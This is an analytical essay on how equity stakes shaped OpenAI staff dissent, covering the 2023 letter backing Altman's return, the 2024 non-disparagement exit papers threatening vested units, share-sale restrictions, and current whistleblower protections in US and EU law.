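Testimony from 2026 supports a different explanation. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left years before, sued the company and Altman for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and did not have to decide why staff had signed the letter. But two signatories testified about why they had signed.

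Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to Sarkari Forms. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

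Campbell and Sutskever were both speaking more than two years later, and few witnesses would volunteer that they had acted for money. Campbell's account is still fairly believable, because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, she criticised OpenAI's safety record in the same testimony, and her reason for signing was unflattering to Altman. Sutskever had risked OpenAI's value when he voted to dismiss Altman, so the price of his shares cannot have been his only concern.

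It is hard to tell whether money moved the staff, because a collapse would have destroyed their shares, their jobs and the research programme together. An employee who said she wanted to save the company might have been thinking of any or all of these, and might not have known which mattered most to her.

### The threat to leave for Microsoft

Few of the signatories seem to have wanted to work at Microsoft. Staff told Business Insider that they saw it as slow and bureaucratic, and a former employee still in touch with colleagues called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". In the letter, staff said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. These assurances were only verbal, according to an article reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023).

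Staff could probably have found well-paid work elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reports that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the full pay, including shares, of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Their existing equity units were less secure than their job prospects. SemiAnalysis guessed that Microsoft would replace the units with packages worth more than $10m for people who had been at OpenAI for several years, but Wccftech reports that one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay for the lost equity at all.

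These doubts count against the idea that staff were willing to move to Microsoft simply for the money. The tender offer gave them a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, but much less reason to follow him to Microsoft if he didn't return.

The dismissal had also made it cheaper to resign. In the worked example earlier, an engineer lost $6m in unvested shares by leaving. If Altman's absence had cut the value of her shares by 90%, leaving would have cost her only $0.6m. Large stakes could not keep staff at the company once they expected those stakes to collapse anyway, which made the threat to resign more believable even if many signatories hoped never to carry it out.

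### Pressure to sign

Some employees felt pressed to sign the letter, according to Wccftech. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that Toner went further, saying staff supported Altman because they were afraid of what might happen to them if they opposed him. Toner had lost her board seat in the fight, so she had an interest in explaining the letter that way. But pressure would have grown during the day even without threats, because each new signature made Altman's return more likely and colleagues could see who hadn't signed.

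Pressure also helps explain why individual employees signed, which is puzzling if their motive was financial. The tender would go ahead for everyone or for no one, so an employee who stayed out of the revolt would have gained just as much from its success. Suppose Altman's return was worth $2m to her and her signature raised the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing was then worth $2,000 to her on average, a small reward for threatening to quit. The incentive could have been much larger for one of the letter's organisers. If he stood to gain $10m and his efforts raised the chance by ten percentage points, they were worth $1m to him on average.

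These figures are invented, but they suggest that money could have mattered a lot to the people who started the letter and much less directly to those who signed it that afternoon. By then signing carried little risk, since no board could dismiss almost the whole company, and refusing to sign drew more attention than signing.

### The people who did not sign

On the Monday evening count, 23 employees had not signed. Four of them appear to have been Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike and Sutskever jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on that team, and Kokotajlo and O'Keefe worked on governance and policy.

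At least two of the four said the board should go. Leike publicly called on it to resign. Aschenbrenner later said he had agreed that the directors should leave but disliked details of the letter, particularly that it did not ask for the new board to be independent. The signatories had asked for two new "lead independent directors", so he may have wanted a stronger guarantee. He also said there had been pressure to sign. O'Keefe's and Kokotajlo's reasons are less clear.

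Safety researchers may have been less willing than their colleagues to sign. An OpenAI paper on using one AI model to explain the workings of another had nine authors who still worked at the company. A forum commenter found that only five of them were among the roughly 700 people who had signed so far. Nine people is a tiny sample, though, and the others may have signed later that day. Campbell, who also worked on safety, did sign.

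All four apparent non-signatories had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company told him it was firing him for raising security concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI also accused him of sharing sensitive information, which he denies. This doesn't show that the company punished people for not signing. Sutskever, who did sign, resigned in the same week as Leike.

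The amount of equity these four people held in November 2023 is not public, so we can't tell whether they had less to lose than their colleagues. Kokotajlo later gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, which suggests that money influenced him less than it does most people. The only visible difference between the other three and the majority is a particular interest in AI safety, which fits the conviction view better than any explanation based on equity.

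### Dissent that protects the share price

A very large number of staff defied the people with formal authority over them by signing the letter, but most shareholders wanted this dissent to succeed. This suggests a change to the deterrence view. A large equity stake may discourage dissent that would lower the share price but encourage dissent that would protect it.

The warning from the risk evaluator discussed earlier could lower the share price, while an OpenAI employee who signed the letter was trying to keep the price from falling. Both opposed whoever was in charge, but owning shares gave the evaluator a reason to stay silent and the employee a reason to sign.

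Whether a protest threatens or protects the value of employees' shares matters more for a group than for one person. Someone organising a refusal to train a dangerous model has to ask her colleagues to accept a loss, and those with the largest stakes have the most to lose, whereas the organisers of the November letter could offer their colleagues a gain. Because they held shares, hundreds of people with different opinions of Altman stood to gain from the same result at the same moment, which made it easier for them to act together.

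Dissent that protects a company's share price also attracts powerful allies. OpenAI's operating chief, Brad Lightcap, made his first call on the Friday to Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder. Business Insider's *Josh Kushner uses 'Lord of the Rings'* quotes Kushner as saying that Thrive "immediately went to war". Investors considered suing the board, partly because they feared that OpenAI could become worthless, according to *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023). Microsoft offered jobs to staff who were threatening to leave. Staff who refuse work on safety grounds can't expect such help from investors.

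The relevant effect on the equity price is the one staff expected when they signed the letter. The letter could have ruined OpenAI if the directors had refused to back down and hundreds of people had left. Staff presumably thought this unlikely, or thought the company would fail without Altman anyway.

Staff can have unselfish reasons to protect the share price. Campbell signed for the sake of safety, and refusing to ship a defective product could protect both the customers and the company's valuation. But when a risk falls mostly on outsiders and a delay would be expensive, concern for the share price doesn't give staff a reason to refuse.

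### How much one episode can prove

The high number of signatures limits how much the tender can explain. If half of the 770 employees (385 people) had no right to sell in it, and all 23 people who did not sign were in that half, 362 of the 385, or 94%, still signed. People with no cash coming from the tender would then have joined the revolt almost as readily as everyone else. They still held units that could lose value, so the calculation does much less to rule out an effect from shares in general.

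A better test would need employees whose financial interests conflicted with their loyalties. In November 2023, almost every motive favored bringing Altman back. His return seemed likely to save the tender, the jobs and the research, and it would please a popular chief executive who might remember who had supported him. Any one of these reasons could have been enough for a given employee. The episode disproves the idea that large stakes always make staff passive. It is also what we would expect if shares encourage dissent that protects their price, but staff without shares might have signed a similar letter.

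I would put more weight on money for the organisers than for the rest, given how much they reportedly had at stake.

The episode offers less evidence that owning shares deters staff from dissent that would lower the share price. The closest evidence comes from the senior executives, several of whom had complained to the board about Altman. OpenAI later said that its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for his return. Those who had complained may have changed course because the dismissal threatened the value of their shares. They may also have feared Altman, as Toner believes the staff did, or have wanted the board to restrain him without removing him.

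## OpenAI's exit papers and the threat to vested shares in 2024

Six months after OpenAI's staff revolted to bring Sam Altman back, many of them learned that the company could cancel equity they had already earned. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing all their vested profit participation units, which OpenAI gave staff at the time instead of ordinary shares. Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI dropped it within a week.

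OpenAI's exit papers added all of a leaver's vested units to what she stood to lose, even if she had no plans to criticise anyone, because failing to sign was enough to forfeit them.

### From a release of claims to lifelong silence

Staff held their units through Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up for the purpose. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out its rules. A quarter of the units vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Departing staff had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over past events. If they did not sign, their vested units fell to zero along with the unvested ones.

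A new recruit could easily have thought this rule harmless, because companies often ask for a release of claims when they pay severance, and the rule didn't mention criticism. But it let OpenAI decide what form of release to accept, and the release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff required far more than a promise not to sue.

The employee had to agree not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered the company's officers, directors and investors, and it had no end date. She had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but she was responsible if one of them told anybody else. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs. In return for signing, she received only the right to keep units she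 had already earned.

She could still report to government agencies and use certain labour-law rights, such as acting together with colleagues, but she gave up any money that an agency might win for her. A complaint to the SEC later challenged OpenAI's agreements.

Piper reports that even acknowledging the agreement's existence breached it. The release itself forbids disclosing its "terms", which has nearly the same effect, because an employee who said that she had signed something and couldn't discuss it would have revealed the main term.

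A few days after Piper's first article, Vox published the papers and described two cases in which they expired after seven days. The Aestas rules allowed 60 days, so the shorter deadline came from the release. One employee asked for another week to review the documents, and OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Anyone who missed the deadline would have had to get a new copy from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out.

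The Aestas rules also let OpenAI remove a holder and then reduce that person's vested units to zero. It could do this for "Cause", a term that companies usually apply to serious misconduct, or if it decided in good faith that keeping the person as a holder would be materially adverse to its interests. Dismissal alone was not enough, although Vox describes the power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. But an employee who refused an important piece of work could not have known whether managers would call it cause, so on paper her vested units were also at risk.

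Several of OpenAI's most senior people signed these papers.

| Document | Effect on vested units | Signed for OpenAI by |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas company agreement, April 2023 | Lost if the leaver signs no release within 60 days | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Tells the leaver about the 60-day rule | Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel |
| General release, 2024 | Kept in return for silence | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

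Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times. He signed for the OpenAI entity that managed Aestas, and that entity also signed for the members under a power of attorney. The staff who held units therefore didn't sign it themselves.

### Why the threat could work without a single cancellation

OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested units. Even if an employee deciding whether to speak out in early 2024 had known this, it could not have reassured her much, because OpenAI would have had nobody to punish if nobody had openly broken the agreement.

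A clean record becomes reassuring only when many people have tested the threat. Suppose OpenAI cancels a critic's units with some fixed probability p, and n people have broken the release without losing anything. The chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious person might plan for the highest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table applies this to someone with $2m in vested units.

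| Known critics who kept their units | Highest plausible chance of losing the units | Average loss at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (the record rules nothing out) | $2m |
| 5 | 45% | $0.9m |
| 20 | 14% | $0.28m |
| 100 | 3% | $0.06m |

Secrecy made it hard for people leaving OpenAI to judge whether the company would act on its threat to their vested equity. If a leaver saw a former colleague criticise OpenAI, she couldn't tell whether that person had signed the exit agreement, and anyone who had signed would break the agreement by telling her. She could test the threat directly only by breaking her own agreement, which would put all her units at risk.

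Selling the units would not have made her entirely safe. The release made anyone who broke it liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that this liability had no cap. A claim could therefore reach even the cash from an earlier tender offer. A ruinous award seems unlikely, because OpenAI would have had to prove how much harm a few critical remarks had done, which is difficult. But the legal fees could have been large, and the release generally required the loser of a dispute to pay the winner's fees.

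The promise of silence may not have been binding. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it was unenforceable because a contract can't add new terms at the end, and staff who agree to a general release have agreed only to waive legal claims. Its author had not seen the contracts. The Aestas rules lend the argument some support, since they also mention only claims. Still, no court had ruled on it, and an employee who was 80% sure that the clause was void faced a 20% chance of being wrong, with $2m at stake.

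### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The best-known person to refuse to sign the release was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned two years later because he was losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He believed he would lose his vested units by not signing.

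TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts those units at about $2m. In replies on *simeon c's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, Kokotajlo wrote that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said the family was doing fine and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He had wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

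The 85% says more about his decision than the $2m. If his estimate of the family's net worth included the units, losing them would have left 15% of it. The formula used earlier for the felt loss then gives

ln(1 + 0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.9.

A colleague who gave up the same $2m with $10m already in the bank would have felt a loss of only about 0.2. Kokotajlo's loss was closer to the 2.6 felt by the invented engineer at the end of her first year, when the deterrence view fits her best. He refused anyway, which strongly supports the conviction view in his own case, though few people would probably give up most of their family's wealth for the option to speak.

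His refusal also made the agreement harder to keep secret, because the secrecy clause bound only people who had signed. He still had confidentiality duties from when he joined, but he had taken on no new ones, so he could confirm publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing. This gave Piper a named example for her first article. If everyone had signed, former staff could have revealed the terms only by breaking their own agreements.

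One participant in the LessWrong thread considered raising money to replace a substantial part of what Kokotajlo had lost, as a precedent for other safety staff. A fund like that could greatly reduce what people with modest stakes would lose by refusing, but it would be hard to raise enough to replace the $30m in shares that some OpenAI employees sold in October 2025.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his vested units in the end. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. He could not have known this when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence of what he was prepared to lose.

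### Exclusion from share sales

OpenAI could also pressure departing employees without cancelling their units. One former employee declined to sign the first release he received and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and instead told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it organised.

This second threat was almost as serious as the first. The Aestas rules barred holders from selling their units without the company's consent, and OpenAI had no plans to go public, so he might have been unable to sell his units for years. OpenAI could have continued to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

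CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported on 11 June that OpenAI had held three rounds of share sales since 2021. Former staff typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2m each, against $10m for current staff. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offer and had to sell through private deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved.

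A current employee with $8m in vested units could have sold everything in one round. A former employee would have needed four rounds, or about four years if OpenAI held one a year, as it aimed to. The lower limit for former employees therefore gave staff a reason to stay until they had sold, whatever they thought of the company. It applied even to people who had left on good terms.

OpenAI said it separated the groups because including former staff would delay sales for current staff. The law also required it to give all sellers in the same offer certain information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. This requirement is a fair reason to keep a competitor's employees out of the offer, but it doesn't explain why a former employee who had taken a year off could sell only a fifth as much as a current one.

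An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. This did not resolve people's broader concern, because sellers can receive the same price under very different limits, and OpenAI decided who was eligible. In late May, one former employee had asked the company whether, and when, it would exclude people from a sale or force them to sell their units back. He had received no answer by the time CNBC published.

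Some former staff also feared that OpenAI could buy their units back for nothing. The Aestas rules allowed it to redeem a former employee's units at fair market value at any time, and staff had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when they received them. The fear was probably exaggerated, because a unit that gives a share of future profits can be worth nothing when granted and a great deal later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. But even a buyout at a fair price could have hurt former staff, since anyone bought out at the $86bn valuation of early 2024 would have missed the rise to $852bn by August 2026.

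The rules changed within a fortnight, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported on 24 June.

| Issue | Earlier practice | Policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | $2m for former staff and $10m for current staff in at least two rounds | The same limit for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate private deals | Same treatment as other former staff |
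| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |
| More units on offer than investors want | No rule reported | Current staff sell first |
| Rounds for giving units to charity | Probably for current staff only | Not addressed |

The next large sale, in late 2024, included former staff under the looser rules. Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and now helped run its closest rival, Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. If they could sell, former staff who had only criticized OpenAI had much less to fear.

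Former staff still came second whenever sellers outnumbered buyers, and OpenAI could still change the policy they depended on. Such discretion is common. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball over staff share resales but was far from the only private company to do so. Threatening vested shares is much rarer. When Vox asked Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, about the exit papers, she called it "egregious and unusual."

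### The apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, 18 May, Altman wrote on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that OpenAI had never used it, and that it should never have been there. He said he was embarrassed and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

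Altman's signature on the Aestas agreement is the main evidence against his claim that he did not know about the clauses. He had signed the agreement 13 months before, and it states plainly that vested units fall to zero without a release. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

Altman's signature proves that he approved the rule, but not that he had read it. The rule is on page 51 of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers have prepared. The Aestas agreement contains nothing about a lifelong ban on criticism or a seven-day deadline, so Altman could have known about the power to cancel units without knowing how his staff were using it. Internal emails might settle the question. If he didn't know, he paid remarkably little attention to the terms on which staff held most of their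 pay.

Kwon's position is harder to defend. The exit letter he signed is short and states directly that the employee must sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. For anyone with valuable units, that condition is the most important part of the letter, so it is hard to see how a general counsel could have overlooked it. By his own account, OpenAI had known of the problem for about a month before Vox made it public.

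On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested units. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. The people with these mutual clauses were probably senior employees who had been able to negotiate when they left.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, said that OpenAI had promised to release everyone whose clause was not mutual. A reader replied that OpenAI had not actually said "all" and might have left out prominent safety researchers. The reader argued that outsiders wouldn't know, because people still under the agreement couldn't say so. The exception for mutual clauses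 explains the word "majority" more simply, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI secretly left anyone out, though secrecy kept outsiders from checking.

OpenAI had kept the provision for five years, but it backed down within six days of Piper's article. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. Current staff had good reason to be angry for themselves, because almost all of them would leave one day and their vested units were under the same threat. Staff had also defended their shares in November 2023, but at that time the threat was to the shares' value rather than to their right to keep them.

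### What leavers said before and after the release

Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox, but most of them may not have wanted to criticise OpenAI anyway. Someone who left happily for a better job gave up little by promising not to disparage the company.

Their silence about the agreement itself is more telling. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong promise to at least 2017, yet the public learned of it only in 2024. Some leavers may have thought the terms normal or not worth mentioning. But it is hard to believe that nobody would have complained openly about losing vested pay if they could have done so without penalty.

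Despite the secrecy, former staff gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents, and Vox kept its sources anonymous. Leaking the papers broke the same promise as a public complaint would have, but OpenAI would have had more trouble finding out whom to punish. A forfeiture clause may therefore lead some critics to leak anonymously instead of speaking publicly. Outsiders then learn less, because they can't judge how much an unnamed critic knew or what she wanted.

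Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned, but a few days later, on 17 May, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not yet released anyone from the exit agreement, so the agreement did not silence everyone.

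It is not publicly known whether either of them had signed. The release took effect only after both sides had signed, so a departing employee could in principle have criticised OpenAI first and signed afterwards, at the risk that the company would withdraw the offer. Sutskever may also have meant what he wrote.

Soon after the release of 23 May, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who had publicly said they were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement, since those still bound could not admit it. Many of the people missing from the list may never have heard that anyone was asking, or may not have cared to answer, so their absence is weak evidence that they were still bound.

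Some current and former employees remained cautious after the clause was gone. Those who spoke to CNBC in June asked it not to name them, and the one who had written to OpenAI about share sales said he did not yet feel safe from retaliation through his vested equity. But an employee who resigned in early June posted in one of OpenAI's main Slack channels, tagging Altman, that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that month asking for a right to warn about AI risks.

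The end of the threat may explain this new frankness, but Piper's articles had also given staff a fresh grievance and a large audience. Separating the two effects would require a record of what the same people said before and after 23 May, including people with few or no vested units, and there seems to be no such record. The main reasons to think the threat kept at least some people quiet are how long the secrecy lasted and how much money was involved.

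## What a lab may take, withhold or forbid today

OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested units because its staff and the press objected. No court or regulator had ordered it to, and a lab could still legally do some similar things today. American whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. They give little protection to an employee who refuses to build a dangerous but lawful model, and they rarely mention shares.

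### Cancelling vested shares

Whether a company may cancel vested shares depends mainly on the contract and on which state's law governs it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have recently become more willing to enforce forfeiture clauses. *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024) concerned six former partners of a financial firm who were still owed money when they left. Their partnership agreement let the firm keep the money if they competed with it. A lower court found that the clause restrained competition unreasonably and refused to enforce it, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the partners were free to compete and had only agreed to give up a benefit if they did.

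In December 2024, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the same court held that this reasoning also applied outside partnerships. The company wanted back the money a former manager had made by selling shares he had received through RSUs. Under a contract with a repayment term like this, even the cash from an earlier sale would not yet be secure.

Both cases were about competition. A lab could argue that a critic is likewise free to speak and has merely agreed to give up shares for doing so. A court might answer that silence about a public danger is different, or that a company can't make departing employees promise silence to keep shares they have already earned. No Delaware ruling seems to have settled the question.

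The law is less favourable to employers in California, where much of the industry's staff work. The state's supreme court held in 1965 that a company could not cancel a man's pension because he had joined a competitor. State law also generally stops employers from requiring Californian staff to accept another state's law as a condition of the job, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term. Neither rule deals directly with criticism.

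The type of equity may matter too. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not "wages", so the state's strict rules on unpaid wages don't protect them, though an employee can still sue for breach of contract. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's supreme court treated restricted stock as pay that an employee earns by staying until it vests. At Anthropic, vested RSUs may therefore be safer than vested options.

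OpenAI's current position rests on its own promises. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reports that the May 2024 memo also covered non-solicitation terms, which typically stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues. But the memo concerned units that OpenAI has since replaced with shares. Someone who joined in 2026 depends on her own grant documents, which OpenAI has not published. Anthropic's terms should be easier for outsiders to check, because a listed company must file the share plans in which its executives take part.

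The harshest reported terms are at SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay nothing for them if it had fired the employee for cause. The current share terms for xAI's staff are not public and may be milder. If they resemble the 2024 terms, refusing an assignment could put vested shares at risk, as it could under the wording of OpenAI's old rules.

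### Forbidding criticism

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC. A company can break the rule by putting a restrictive clause in an agreement, even if the clause never stops anyone from reporting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18m penalty.

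The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI's 2024 release contained a similar term.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers alleged to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI since, which could mean that it found no breach, that it lost interest once OpenAI changed the agreements, or that it is still investigating. KKC's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, a law firm's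 appeal for new legislation, describes clients who broke illegal agreements with AI companies or gave up vested equity so that they could speak. The firm makes money from such cases, but its account suggests that Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's release, was not alone.

Rule 21F-17 has a narrow purpose. An employee who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has nothing to report to the SEC unless the company has also misled its investors. The rule doesn't protect her if she talks to a journalist.

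California's limits on non-disparagement clauses are broader in one respect, because they also protect public statements. Since 2022, an exit agreement there may not stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must state this exception. The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was about the shortest that California allows. A company may still ask for silence about legal conduct, even if it is reckless, and this is the conduct many AI safety researchers want to discuss.

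Some of Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained such clauses, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

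Severance is extra money for leaving, so these employees, unlike those who left OpenAI, were getting something new in exchange for giving up their right to criticise. But the promise not to enforce these agreements covers safety concerns, and someone who wants to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff might not know whether the promise protects her.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. A lab therefore gets some benefit from an unenforceable clause unless a regulator penalises it for writing one.

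### Excluding someone from a share sale

A private company can largely choose who may sell. American securities law requires a company with registered shares to open a tender offer to every holder of the class it is buying, but the rule doesn't apply to companies that have never registered their shares. OpenAI's June 2024 policy on former staff therefore goes further than the law requires. SpaceX reserved more discretion and, according to the same TechCrunch report, could bar current and former employees from its sales for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking written policies.

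Sayidali and colleagues see control over share sales as one of the main ways a lab can put pressure on its staff, because the lab can require employees to sign a broad non-disclosure agreement before they can take part. This requirement would break Rule 21F-17 if the agreement impeded reports to the SEC. If the agreement only barred criticism of the company's safety record, employees would need protection from another law, which may not exist.

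A listing removes most of this pressure once the lock-up ends.

### A fall in the share price

No law compensates employees whose truthful criticism lowers the price of their shares. Selling first is also risky, because an employee who sells while she knows of a serious danger that is not yet public may be trading illegally. That risk grows with the strength of her evidence. A trading plan she adopted before she learned of the danger would usually protect her.

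An award from the SEC could more than make up for the fall. The agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1m. An $18m penalty would therefore bring $1.8m to $5.4m, more than the $1.4m that the risk evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose. But awards take years, most tips earn nothing, and only violations of securities law count. The federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers no rewards, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains.

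### Dismissal and the loss of unvested shares

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid, and *Schachter* confirmed that an employee who leaves before restricted stock vests has not earned it. Companies can soften this by vesting shares sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff for new staff, partly so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. A recruit dismissed after a few months would then keep the shares that had vested, but would still lose those scheduled for later years.

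Unvested shares are therefore only as safe as the employee's job, and several laws make it illegal to dismiss someone for reporting certain things.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the law with the federal bill, notes that they cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who that includes. These staff may report breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. SB 53 also forbids contracts that would prevent these reports.

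Gantt gives the example of an employee who warned that chatbots were fostering emotional dependence and contributing to psychotic episodes. Such harm would probably not meet SB 53's threshold, but it might well count as a danger to public health under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors at any company, and it protects reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor. The reports may concern a breach of federal law, weak security around advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, because an employer could cite almost any action, however weak, as its response. This seems to be a real problem at AI labs, because nearly all of them have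 safety teams and written procedures they could cite.

Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work, and it can protect those who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so is a reportable breach. An engineer in OpenAI's or Anthropic's Dublin office therefore has broader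 protection than most of her American colleagues. A colleague in San Francisco who sends the same report to Brussels may find it hard to use the directive against her American employer.

Anthropic's listing has also brought its staff under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud and related offences. For example, if Anthropic's prospectus described a safety procedure that the company was not following, an employee who reported this might be protected. OpenAI's staff will get the same protection when the company lists. Gitau and colleagues recount that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the law, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010.

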